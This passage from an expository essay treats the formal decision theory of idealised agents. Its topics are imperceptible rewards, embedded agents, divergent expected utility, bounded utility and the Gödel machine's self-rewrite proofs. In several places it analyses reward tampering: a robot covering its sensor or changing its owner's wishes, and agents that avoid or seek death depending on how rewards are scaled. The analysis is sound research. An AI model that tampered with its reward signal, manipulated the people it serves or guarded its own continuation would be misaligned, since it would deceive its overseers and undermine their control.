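A utility function over states can also shift the tampering to the people the agent serves. If the robot's goal is for its owner to be satisfied with the tank, it might do better by changing the owner than by cleaning the water. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. The robot would then judge next year's tank by the owner's present standards.

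### Rewards the agent may never observe

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from a POMDP whose reward is a function $R: S \to [0,1]$ of the hidden state and need not appear in any observation. Someone who donates to a malaria charity abroad has a goal like this, since they may never see the result.

An agent that maximises expected utility can replace such a reward with its expected value given the history,

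$$ER(h) = E[R(s) \mid h] = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s),$$

where $b$ is the agent's belief. Every policy keeps the same expected utility. In the hiding model, for example, the robot earns 0.1 per cycle for covering the sensor, whatever the reading. Utility over hidden states thus becomes utility over beliefs, which the agent can compute from its history and prior.

The replacement does change the agent's regret, which is the gap between its expected utility and that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Kosoy gives an example with two actions and an observation that never changes. The first reward is 0.5. After that, one action always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0, but the agent never learns which is which. With even odds and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent expects a discounted total of 5, while an informed agent would get 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. If we replace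 the hidden reward with its expected value, every cycle is worth 0.5 and the regret disappears, although the agent has learned nothing.

To rule out such cases, Kosoy defines rewards on "instrumental states". An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action, so two states that no experiment could tell apart are the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward function is a continuous function of these states that gives any probabilistic mixture of them the corresponding average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that this is equivalent to the existence of an experiment $\pi$, certain to end, and a bounded score $r$ for its results, such that

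$$R(\mu) = E_{h \sim \mu^\pi}[\,r(h)\,].$$

The reward of state $\mu$ is the average score the experiment would give if the agent began it in that state. The agent does not have to run the experiment, and running it may do harm. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a shuttered box. Opening the shutter reveals the contents but destroys them, so the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time.

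For the fish tank, the experiment could be to remove the card and take a reading. Covering the sensor then has a value of 0.1 under both the hiding model and the clearing model, because they predict the same reading. Hibbard's utility function would give it a value of 1 under the clearing model, so the two approaches rank the robot's options differently under that model. Kosoy's definition also avoids de Blanc's problem, since every model that predicts observations determines instrumental states. The designer still has to specify a reward on those states, and Kosoy leaves open how best to extend a reward written for a particular model.

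An agent whose reward is defined on instrumental states cannot care about differences it could never detect, including what happens after its own destruction. Kosoy considers a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot receives the same special observation forever after it is destroyed, all such futures are one instrumental state with one reward, whether or not the person survives. A reward defined on ordinary hidden states could distinguish these futures, but then there is no general guarantee that the agent can learn to act well.

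### Utility over the agent's own programs

All these definitions keep the agent's program outside the environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, put it inside. Their policy $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time $t$, including its code and memory, and the environment itself computes what that content becomes next. The value of a sequence of policies is

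$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big],$$

where $\rho$ gives the probability of each next policy, $\gamma_t$ is the weight on time $t$, and $u$ assigns a utility to the sequence so far. There are no separate actions or observations. The designer chooses only the initial program $\pi_1$, up to a maximum length, and the environment does the rest.

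Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a block of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. If the fish-tank robot's program is its heart, the last column of the table gives its utility. The robot's best action is then to stay idle, which has utility 1, whereas under the other utility functions it is to run the filter or cover the sensor.

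According to Orseau and Ring, neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine, as defined, can predict even in principle that people will update its source code. A Gödel machine could accept new code proposed from outside if it could verify a proof that the code was an improvement, but Orseau and Ring regard this as a restricted form of outside modification.

The utility can measure things other than survival. After the first step, $\pi_t$ can cover the whole environment, so $u$ could count the living cells in the entire grid, or the cycles in which the fish tank is clear. For the fish tank, the designer has to specify which patterns of bits count as clear water, much as Hibbard's designer has to describe the water before the agent has a model of it.

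Putting the agent's code in the environment also means that no reward-maximising agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives a reward of 0 to that agent's code and 1 to any other. The agent must also predict what its future programs will do. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, note that it cannot simply assume, as AIXI does, that its future versions will maximise expected utility. It has to establish that they will behave well, as it would for any other part of the environment.

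Embedding an agent in its environment does not determine what it values. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that treat themselves as part of the universe and predict their own actions along with their inputs. These agents are still reinforcement learners, so if their reward came from the sensor in the fish tank, they would have the same reason as AIXI to cover it.

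## When expected utility exists and a best policy exists

Every comparison so far has been between expected utilities, such as 0.6 for going left and 0.5 for staying. Sometimes a program has no expected utility, because the sum that defines it does not converge. In other cases every program has an expected utility but none has the highest. Both problems can arise even for an agent that could prove every truth about its environment.

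### A sum that does not converge

The oldest example is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2^n$ units of utility if this takes $n$ tosses. The expected utility is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 4+\tfrac18\cdot 8+\cdots \;=\; 1+1+1+\cdots,$$

which exceeds every finite number, although each prize is finite. A second game that always pays one unit more is plainly better, but its expected utility is infinite too. The problem is also contagious, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains. An option with any nonzero chance of leading to the game has infinite expected utility, however small the chance.

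If a game can also produce losses, it may have no expected value at all. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) discusses the Pasadena game, in which the player wins $2^n/n$ if $n$ is odd and loses $2^n/n$ if $n$ is even. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the sum $1-\frac12+\frac13-\frac14+\cdots$, which is about 0.69 in that order. If we take two losses after each gain, the same terms add up to about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. Nothing about the game makes one order the right one, so none of these totals is its expected value.

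### De Blanc's theorem

An agent can face such sums without anyone offering it a bet. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, starts from three premises:

- The agent's prior gives a positive probability to every environment that a program can compute. The prior need not be computable, but some program must be able to calculate a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities. A weight proportional to $2^{-i}$ for the $i$-th program would do.
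- Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of inputs the agent receives.
- Utility has no upper bound, and a program can exploit this. Given any number, it can find a finite string of inputs that guarantees at least that much utility, whatever comes afterwards.

The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

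The proof uses a function that grows faster than any computable function. List all programs in order, and let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ prints before halting. Suppose some computable function $f$ were never smaller than $B$. We could then write a program that computes its own position $m$ in the list and prints $f(m)+1$. Since it is one of the first $m$ programs, $B(m)$ would be at least $f(m)+1$, which contradicts the assumption that $f(m)$ is at least $B(m)$. A small change to the argument shows that $B(n)$ exceeds $f(n)$ for infinitely many $n$.

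De Blanc turns each program in the list into an environment. The environment repeats the inputs the agent has already received, then runs the program until it prints a number $N$. The environment then searches for a string of inputs that guarantees a utility of at least $N$, and sends the agent that string regardless of what the agent does.

A program can calculate a lower bound on the probability of each of these environments, and therefore how much utility is enough for the environment's probability times its utility to reach 1. $B$ exceeds this amount infinitely often, so the expected utility contains infinitely many terms of 1 or more and cannot converge.

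Subtracting two policies' utilities in each environment doesn't solve the problem. It cancels the troublesome terms from these environments, which ignore the agent's actions, but other computable environments depend on those actions. Suppose one policy starts by going left and the other by going right. Some computable environments send the high-utility string only to an agent that went left, and others only to one that went right. The differences then include infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1, so they have no sum either.

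A commenter on Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) describes a shorter route, which uses an environment programmed to pick a target utility at random with St. Petersburg odds and then search for an outcome that reaches it. This environment is itself a St. Petersburg game, and a prior over all computable environments gives it some probability.

For a single choice, de Blanc (2007) had already proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that, under a prior of this kind, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

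### Which premise to drop

De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy. AIXI's discounted return is bounded, so it always has an expectation. Schmidhuber's undiscounted total may be unbounded, because a machine with no maximum lifetime can collect any amount of reward. His gasoline robot's total has an expectation because the robot lives for at most 100 years. Suppose instead that a robot earned 1 per cycle and, for each positive integer $n$, had a probability of $1/2^n$ of living for $2^n$ cycles. Its expected total would be the St. Petersburg sum, which is infinite.

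De Blanc regards the second premise as perhaps the most questionable, because an agent that satisfies it is like a person who cares about their perceptions of family and friends instead of the people themselves. Without this premise, the theorem no longer applies, but expected utility is still not guaranteed to converge. For example, a robot that values the number of days on which a fish tank is clear could still face a St. Petersburg sum over hidden states.

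Another possibility is a utility function that no program can exploit. De Blanc's example is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's inputs. This length has no upper bound, but its expected value is finite if the $i$-th program has a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$. The $i$-th program is only about $\log_2 i$ bits long, so utility grows far more slowly than probability shrinks.

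The agent could also keep expected utility finite by considering fewer environments. Even if utility is unbounded, its expectation is finite when very large utilities are improbable enough. For example, if a prize of $2^n$ had probability $1/4^n$, the prizes would contribute $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\cdots = 1$. A prior over all programs can't guarantee this, because short programs can produce enormous utilities.

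Some philosophers reject the bound. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that some perfectly coherent preferences require unbounded utilities, and that banning them merely to avoid puzzles is ad hoc. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory so that it can rank options like the Pasadena game. He argues that real choices may be like this, because the value of the distant future may have no expected value.

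Christiano shows that unbounded preferences cause problems even without a utility function. In the example, each prize in an infinite series is more than twice as good as the last, and a lottery gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. Replacing every outcome with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up improves each outcome but leaves the lottery's overall probabilities unchanged, so the lottery is better than itself. The argument assumes that improving every outcome of an infinite lottery improves the lottery, and several commenters would give up that assumption first.

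I think a bounded utility function is the better choice for an agent that needs proofs, but it can make large gains count for very little. If the value of $N$ clear days is $1-1/(1+N)$, going from a thousand clear days to a million adds less than 0.001, so the agent would accept almost no risk to gain the extra days.

### Always better to wait

Even with bounded utility, there may be no best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent receives a single undiscounted reward when it first takes a certain action, and the reward is $1-1/t$ if it does so at cycle $t$. Acting at cycle 2 earns 0.5, and acting at cycle 100 earns 0.99. Acting one cycle later always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns 0.

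A self-rewriting agent could end up with a utility of 0 by following a series of correct proofs. Suppose it plans to act at cycle 10, and compares plans as if it would never change the one it chose. Before cycle 10 it proves that acting at cycle 11 is better, and rewrites itself to wait. Before cycle 11 it proves the same about cycle 12, and this continues forever, so it never acts.

Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar mistake. Each evening, a man in Hell accepts one more day there in exchange for two more days in Heaven later, so he never leaves. He mistakenly judges each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. They recommend binding oneself to a plan where possible. When utility is bounded, as in the waiting example, picking a large number brings utility close to its limit. The self-rewriting agent could earn 0.999 by installing a program that acts at cycle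 1,000 and has no proof searcher.

Wyeth and Hutter avoid such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. Take an infinite history $\omega$ and consider every infinite history $\omega'$ that shares its first $n$ cycles. As $n$ grows, the lowest and highest utilities among these histories must both approach the utility of $\omega$:

$$u(\omega)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\omega'\sqsupseteq\,\omega_{1:n}}u(\omega')=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\omega'\sqsupseteq\,\omega_{1:n}}u(\omega').$$

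In other words, histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The waiting example violates this at the history in which the agent never acts. That history has utility 0, but the agent could still earn a reward close to 1 no matter how long it has waited.

With discounting, the example has a best policy. If we multiply a reward at cycle $t$ by $0.9^t$, acting at cycles 3, 4 and 5 is worth about 0.486, 0.492 and 0.472, so the agent should act at cycle 4.

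If there are finitely many possible actions and inputs per cycle, continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists. It also guarantees that utility is bounded, which rules out de Blanc's problem. If utility were unbounded, it would still be unbounded over the histories that begin with some particular first cycle, then over those that continue with some particular second cycle, and so on. The function could not be continuous at the infinite history that these cycles form.

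Continuity excludes some sensible goals. Arntzenius and colleagues describe an agent, Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Always saying "1" is an optimal policy, but no single answer affects the result. An agent that considered changing only one answer at a time would find nothing to improve.

Boundedness and continuity also matter in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which studies populations of programs that design their successors. If average utility is a bounded and continuous function of fitness, and the programs' fitness converges to a single level, then their expected utility converges to the average utility at that level. Without a bound, programs that become rarer but more harmful could prevent this convergence. A loss of $n$ with probability $1/n$ lowers expected utility by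 1, however large $n$ gets.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are programs, and some of these predict a few inputs and then run forever without predicting another. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities of the possible next inputs may therefore add up to less than 1, say 0.8. An agent with utilities over whole histories needs some way to value the missing 0.2.

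*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. The paper proves that, for a reward maximiser, this is equivalent to a chance of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. An agent whose rewards are all positive therefore avoids certain death, while one whose rewards are all negative seeks it. This means that subtracting the same amount from every reward can change the agent's choices, which it ordinarily would not.

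Such an agent also cannot learn from its own death. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to a safe environment and one that kills it with probability 0.1 per cycle but otherwise looks the same. After surviving 20 cycles, it assigns the dangerous environment a probability of only about 0.11, even if it is in that environment.

Wyeth and Hutter let the designer assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones, so death need not be worth 0 further reward. But they know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to death. They suggest that it could equally represent ignorance, since the hypothesis has simply stopped predicting. Each way of sharing out the missing probability among the possible continuations then gives a different distribution, and the agent uses the lowest expected utility among them. This is the worst-case rule from the left-or-right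 example, applied to a set of distributions that comes from the gaps in the agent's hypotheses. (The mathematical tool is the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up.)

Their "perilous" environment shows what is at stake. The agent chooses action 1 or action 2 in each cycle and receives a reward equal to the action's number, but action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. A reward at cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\cdots=1$. If the end of the history means death, always choosing action 2 is worth

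$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac23.$$

If it means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per cycle, because the environment has no lower reward. This minimum contributes a total of 1, and the extra reward in cycles the agent survives adds an expected 1/3. Action 2 is then worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice.

A third approach, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The possibility of termination then disappears, and action 2 is worth 2.

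| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that action 1 has reward 0 and action 2 has reward 1, the death interpretation gives 0 for action 1 and 1/3 for action 2. Action 2 now ranks higher, although the environment has not changed in any way that should matter. The ignorance interpretation gives the same two values, and its ranking is the same as before. The two interpretations agree here because the lowest possible reward is now 0, the same as the value of death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that they agree whenever discounted rewards are never negative and can be 0.

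The ignorance interpretation avoids this dependence on the reward scale, but the pessimism needs its own justification. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify it, and suggest looking for a better way to rescale. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth considers it one line of evidence that pessimism may be natural, but says the implications need further study.

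### Approximating a value from below

The choice of interpretation also affects what a program can calculate. A program approximates a value from below if it produces a rising sequence of lower bounds that converges to the value, though there may be no way to tell how close any given bound is. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can do this for the ignorance value of a policy if utility is continuous and never negative, and if programs can approximate both the utility function and the probabilities of histories from below. They prove the same for the value of the best policy, using a program that works on all the deterministic policies in parallel and keeps the highest lower bound found so far.

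The method works because the program can start by assigning the lowest possible utility to all the probability it has not yet accounted for. As it runs the hypotheses for longer, it finds more of their predictions, which can raise the estimate but never lower it.

With negative rewards, a program may not be able to approximate the value from below under the death interpretation, where missing probability contributes 0 further reward. Suppose the program has found no predictions yet and estimates a value of 0. It then finds a probability of 0.3 that the agent will receive a reward of −1 and nothing else, so it must lower its estimate to −0.3. If no reward is positive, the program can approximate the value from above instead. With both positive and negative rewards, new predictions can move the estimate in either direction.

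Updating on a history causes a similar problem, because the agent has to divide by the history's probability, and its estimate of that probability may still be rising. If it only needs the best way to continue, it can skip the division, because dividing would scale every option by the same amount.

If a new program is worth more than 0.7, an approximation from below can show this, because one of the lower bounds will eventually pass 0.7. To show that the new program is better than the old one, the agent also needs an upper bound on the old program's value, which approximation from below does not provide.

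## The target theorem: what the agent must prove before it changes

An upper bound on the old program's value is especially hard to prove in a Gödel machine, because the old program is searching for better programs, and its value includes whatever it would find. But a successful proof therefore takes those future discoveries into account, as well as the current code of the two programs.

### A solver and a searcher

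The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. The solver chooses outputs, and the searcher looks for a switch program and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, who was then building a Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's group, describes a third part, a scheduler that divides the processor's time between the other two. The searcher may propose changes to any of the three parts, and one of the simplest rewrites on Schmidhuber's list changes only how much time the solver and the searcher each get.

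The searcher does not generate proofs directly. It tests proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs. This matters because a short program can write a long proof, much as a loop of a few instructions can work through ten thousand similar cases. A technique can read any part of the machine's state, and it has six special instructions:

- *get-axiom* adds an axiom to the current proof.
- *apply-rule* applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines and adds the result. If the rule does not fit, the technique stops.
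- *delete-theorem* removes a line to free storage.
- *state2theorem* reads some bits of the machine's state and adds their values as a theorem.
- *set-switchprog* copies a piece of code from the technique's scratch space into the place reserved for the switch program.
- *check* tests whether the proof is finished and, if it is, starts the switch.

No other instruction can alter the proof. Every line is therefore an axiom, an observation or a correct inference, and the machine never has to verify a finished proof separately.

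The bits the machine observes may change while it is reading them. For example, the instruction pointer, which marks the machine's place in its program, moves with every instruction, including those that read it. *State2theorem* first checks whether the requested bits could change during the reading, and does nothing if they could. Steunebrink's test system, Sleight, normally interrupts a process before inspecting it. According to MIRI's interview, it can do so at about 50 million points per second on an ordinary desktop computer.

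### Six kinds of axiom

Schmidhuber's example of an easy problem is an environment where the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. The table shows what each kind of axiom might include for such a machine.

| Kind of axiom | Subject | Example for the lever machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's storage | The instruction pointer goes up by 1 each cycle unless the program jumps |
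| Reward | The value of inputs and the cost of actions and computation | No cycle brings a reward above 1, and computation is free |
| Environment | How inputs depend on outputs | A cycle brings a reward of 1 if the machine presses the lever, and 0 otherwise |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of bit strings | If a reward never exceeds 1, its expected value doesn't either |
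| Initial state | The contents of storage at cycle 1, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 start as 010 |
| Utility | The quantity to maximise | Expected total reward from now to the end of life |

The initial-state axioms can describe the software even though they are part of it, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. A description of this kind is enough, so the software does not need to contain a complete copy of itself, which could not fit.

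The hardware axioms assume that the machine's circuits never make a mistake. Real circuits do, and Schmidhuber suggests that a more realistic machine would have to treat its theorems as true only with some probability.

### From a proof to a switch

The switch bit is a single bit in the machine's storage that starts at 0. The target theorem compares the utility of having it at 1 with the utility of having it at 0, at some cycle $t_1$:

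$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\;Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\;Env(t_1)\big].$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means replacing the switch bit in the machine's state at $t_1$ with the given value and leaving everything else unchanged. In words, the theorem is that the machine can expect more reward from cycle $t_1$ to the end of its life if the switch bit is 1 at $t_1$ than if it is 0. Both sides of the inequality contain the same environment state, which the machine may be unable to observe.

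The cycle $t_1$ lies in the future because proving and switching take time. A theorem about the present would be out of date before the machine could act on it. When a technique calls *check*, the machine does the following:

1. It tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem.
2. It tests whether there is still time to set the switch bit before cycle $t_1$. If there isn't, *check* ends and the search continues.
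3. It sets the switch bit to 1.
4. It reads the clock repeatedly until $t_1$ has passed.
5. It runs the switch program.

If a technique finishes at cycle 9,000 with a proof about cycle 10,000, the switch goes ahead. If it finishes at cycle 10,200, the proof is still correct but useless, and the machine needs another with a later $t_1$. Only *check* can set the switch bit or start the switch program.

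### The value of carrying on

If the switch bit is 0, the machine keeps searching and may switch to another program later. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore includes the value of every rewrite the machine might later make, weighted by its probability. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes this as a comparison between "two lifelong utility paths".

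Suppose the searcher has found a switch program X that would earn 100 over the rest of the machine's life. Another program Y, which the searcher has not reached yet, would earn 120 if it started at the same moment. If finding Y and proving its worth would use up time worth 10, continuing to search is worth 120 − 10 = 110. The target theorem for X is then false, and a machine with a sound formal system will not switch to X. If finding Y and proving its worth would use up time worth 30, continuing to search is worth only 90. The target theorem is then true, and the machine switches to X as soon as it proves the theorem.

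A program that improves step by step and accepts every small gain can reach a point where no small change helps, although a large one would. The Gödel machine avoids this by rejecting a small gain if accepting it would prevent a larger one it would otherwise have found.

It also makes the first rewrite difficult. The machine has to show that the switch program beats a future in which the search continues, and it usually cannot run that search ahead of time to see the result. If the switch program leaves the searcher in place, the left-hand side of the target theorem also includes later rewrites.

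### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's main result about these rewrites assumes that the axioms can formally define the utility function, that the formal system A is consistent, and that the machine makes the change by proving a target theorem. The design guarantees the third premise as long as there is no other way to reach the switch program. If all three hold, starting the switch program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later.

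The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of waiting, so the proof's conclusion follows directly if the target theorem is true. Schmidhuber requires only that A be consistent, but the argument needs A to be sound.

"Globally optimal" is a strong name for this property. In the example, switching to program X is globally optimal when finding program Y would take 30, even though Y is better. Schmidhuber does say that the optimality is relative to the machine's resources and its initial proof searcher. Oddly, this means more rewrites count as optimal when the searcher is worse. A machine with a fast searcher that could find Y for 10 cannot switch to X, while a machine with a slow searcher may, and the theorem applies to both.

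The theorem also does not guarantee that a rewrite will ever happen. A machine that searches for its whole lifetime without finding a proof makes no change, so the theorem holds for it trivially.

Schmidhuber argues that the target theorem covers later rewrites as well as the first, because the value of the switch program depends on everything the new code will do, including its own later rewrites. If the switch program installed a careless searcher that was likely to ruin the machine with its first change, the expected utility of switching would be low and the proof would fail.

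A single proof covers every level of self-improvement, which Schmidhuber considers one of the most important features of the design. Other self-improving programs need one level of code to improve the solver, a second level to improve the first, and so on. The drawback of a single proof is that it may have to deal with what future versions of the machine will accept as proven, and it is hard to prove within a formal system that the system's own proofs can be trusted.

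### A lever that pays every cycle

The lever is an easy case because the proof can avoid nearly all of this. Schmidhuber pairs the lever with a slow initial solver, AIXI(t,l), a version of AIXI that Hutter designed to run on a real computer. Before acting, AIXI(t,l) goes through every proof up to some length $L$ and keeps the short, fast programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. Then, in each cycle, it runs all of those programs and follows the one whose estimate is highest.

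The number of steps in the set-up phase is proportional to $L\cdot 2^L$. With $L=20$ and a constant factor of 1, that is about 21 million steps, during which the machine earns nothing. (Proofs of 20 symbols are absurdly short. With $L=100$, the set-up would take about $10^{32}$ steps.) Let the machine live for 30 million cycles, and let the searcher find a switch program that does nothing but press the lever. The target theorem is about cycle 10,000, and the switch program needs 10 cycles to get going. Switching is then worth

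$$30{,}000{,}000 - 10{,}000 - 10 = 29{,}989{,}990.$$

The value of carrying on is much less clear. If the machine never found another switch program, it would wait through the set-up phase and earn at most about 9 million afterwards. But the searcher might well find the same lever program again and switch at cycle 20,000, which would be worth 29,979,990. Proving which of these would happen would require tracing the searcher through thousands of steps.

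It doesn't need to. Let $T$ be the length of the machine's life. The proof can go as follows:

1. If the switch bit is 1, the machine presses the lever in every cycle after the first 10. Its utility is at least $T - t_1 - 10$.
2. If the switch bit is 0, the machine goes on with its set-up and its search. Applying the hardware axioms one cycle at a time shows that it does not touch the lever in the next 100 cycles. After that it earns at most 1 per cycle, whatever it does, so its utility is at most $T - t_1 - 100$.
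3. The first number exceeds the second by 90.

The proof shows which utility is higher, but not whether carrying on is worth 9 million or nearly 30 million. It does not use the value of $T$ either, because $T$ cancels. The machine could make the same argument without knowing how long it will run, as long as it is sure to last another 100 cycles and pressing the lever does not change its lifespan. The argument also does not involve probabilities, so if the axioms guarantee the lever's behaviour, the switch program is better under every distribution in $M$.

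Once the machine has switched, it no longer needs its searcher, which the switch program may delete. Schmidhuber remarks that in some uninteresting environments, a machine gets the most reward by becoming dumb.

Most of this argument depends on the axiom that no cycle gives a reward above 1. Without it, the environment might contain a second lever that gives 5 per cycle, which AIXI(t,l) would find once its set-up was complete. Nine million cycles at 5 each would give a total reward of 45 million, more than the first lever could give in the machine's whole life. The bound in step 2 would no longer hold, and if $M$ included such an environment, the switch program would not be better under every distribution.

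Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine cannot prove that any action is strictly better than remaining a Gödel machine. The machine cannot prove that its own formal system is consistent, so it cannot rule out that its searcher will find a contradiction, use it to "prove" a target theorem for some arbitrary program, and happen to pick the best program there is. Carrying on might therefore be better than any particular switch.

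Their conclusion does not hold for the lever, because even the best program could not make up for the 100 cycles in which the machine was not pressing it. The argument applies wherever a lucky accident could make up for the delay, as with the second lever, and most interesting environments are probably like that.

The lever example also shows a weakness in how the machine chooses $t_1$. The target theorem compares the two futures only from $t_1$ onwards, so it ignores any reward the machine loses before then. A proof technique could set $t_1$ to cycle 20 million. The set-up phase would still be running then, so switching to the lever would still be better than carrying on, and the target theorem would be true. *Check* would set the switch bit and then wait nearly 20 million cycles, losing nearly 20 million in reward. As Schmidhuber describes it, *check* rejects a $t_1$ that comes too soon,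 but not one that comes needlessly late. The designer could fix this by limiting how far ahead $t_1$ may be.

### "Higher" or "at least as high"

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with $\geq$ in place of $>$. The machine then rewrites itself once it proves that the change will not make things worse. The Global Optimality Theorem still holds if "higher than" is changed to "at least as high as".

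The two forms differ only when there could be a tie, but ties matter a good deal when the machine does not know its environment. Suppose the lever may be disconnected, in which case no action earns a reward. Switching gains at least 90 if the lever works, and ties with carrying on at 0 if it doesn't. The switch program is therefore not strictly better under every distribution, so a machine that requires strict improvement will not adopt it unless its solver happens to try the lever and gets a reward. That machine could miss nearly 30 million in reward, although switching carries no risk. The relaxed target theorem is true and easy to prove, so a machine that uses it starts pressing the lever.

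A prior could also make the strict form provable. If the axioms give the working lever a probability of just 0.01, the expected gain from switching is at least 0.9.

A drawback of the relaxed form is that it allows pointless rewrites. One example is the machine that is rewarded at the end of its life for a short round trip through a network. Once it has stored a route that is provably the shortest, any rewrite that leaves the route alone is exactly as good as keeping the current code. The machine could then keep replacing its code with equally good code for the rest of its life, whereas under the strict form it would stop changing. Penalties for computation would again break many of these ties.

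Schmidhuber uses the relaxed form in an example about a machine that controls an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should set off now and leave the details for later. He expects that proving the value of a limited rewrite like this one will often be easier than proving the value of a complete overhaul.

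Fallenstein and Soares also use "at least as good" in their proof-based agent, but they compare each action with a fixed fallback action, such as doing nothing. One part of the agent suggests an action with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. Another part checks the proof, and the agent takes the fallback action if the check fails. If the formal system is sound, the agent never does worse than the fallback. This guarantee is weaker than the Gödel machine's and easier to obtain, because the fallback does not include the results of further search.

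### How the proof search shares out its time

The searcher cannot determine in advance which proof techniques will work or even stop, so it runs them all for limited times and gives more time to those with higher initial probability. If techniques consist of instructions from a set of $K$, the probability of a technique with $n$ instructions might be $K^{-n}$, so shorter techniques get more time each.

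The search runs in phases $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. In phase $i$, the searcher runs every technique $w$ whose probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. It erases whatever each technique wrote in its scratch space before starting the next one. Each phase allows every technique twice as many steps as the phase before.

For example, a technique with probability 1/1,024 that needs 500 steps to produce its proof gets only 256 steps in phase 18, which is too few. In phase 19 it gets 512 and succeeds. The probabilities of all the techniques add up to at most 1, so phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps, not counting the erasing. All 19 phases together take at most about 1.05 million steps, whereas someone who already knew which technique to use would have needed 500.

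Schmidhuber proves that this search is optimal up to a constant factor. If some technique can prove theorems of difficulty $k$ in at most $f(k)$ steps, no matter when it starts, the search needs at most a constant times $f(k)$ steps. The constant is roughly $1/P(w)$ and does not grow with the difficulty of the theorem.

The constant factor can still be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a technique of 20 instructions has a probability of $10^{-20}$, so the search could take around $10^{20}$ steps to find it. At a billion steps per second, that is about 3,200 years. A guarantee of this kind is useful for proving many theorems of increasing difficulty, but it is little use to a machine that needs one particular proof before its lifetime ends, since any finite search time is within some constant factor of any other.

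Schmidhuber acknowledges that this kind of optimality can hide huge slowdowns, and presents the Gödel machine as the remedy. Every lost cycle affects its utility, so a rewrite that made the search a thousand times faster could have a provable target theorem. A hardwired search could never improve itself like this. But the Gödel machine would have to use the slow search to find the proof.

After a first success, the search can build on it if the rewrite leaves the searcher intact. The machine can then store the successful technique and spend half its time on new techniques that begin with it. This method comes from *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004), which reports experiments on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. Reusing earlier solutions made the search about 1,000 times faster, and the program solved the puzzle with 30 disks, which takes more than a billion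 moves. The method's total search time is at most about 8 times the ideal, but the ideal is still the running time of the right technique divided by its probability.

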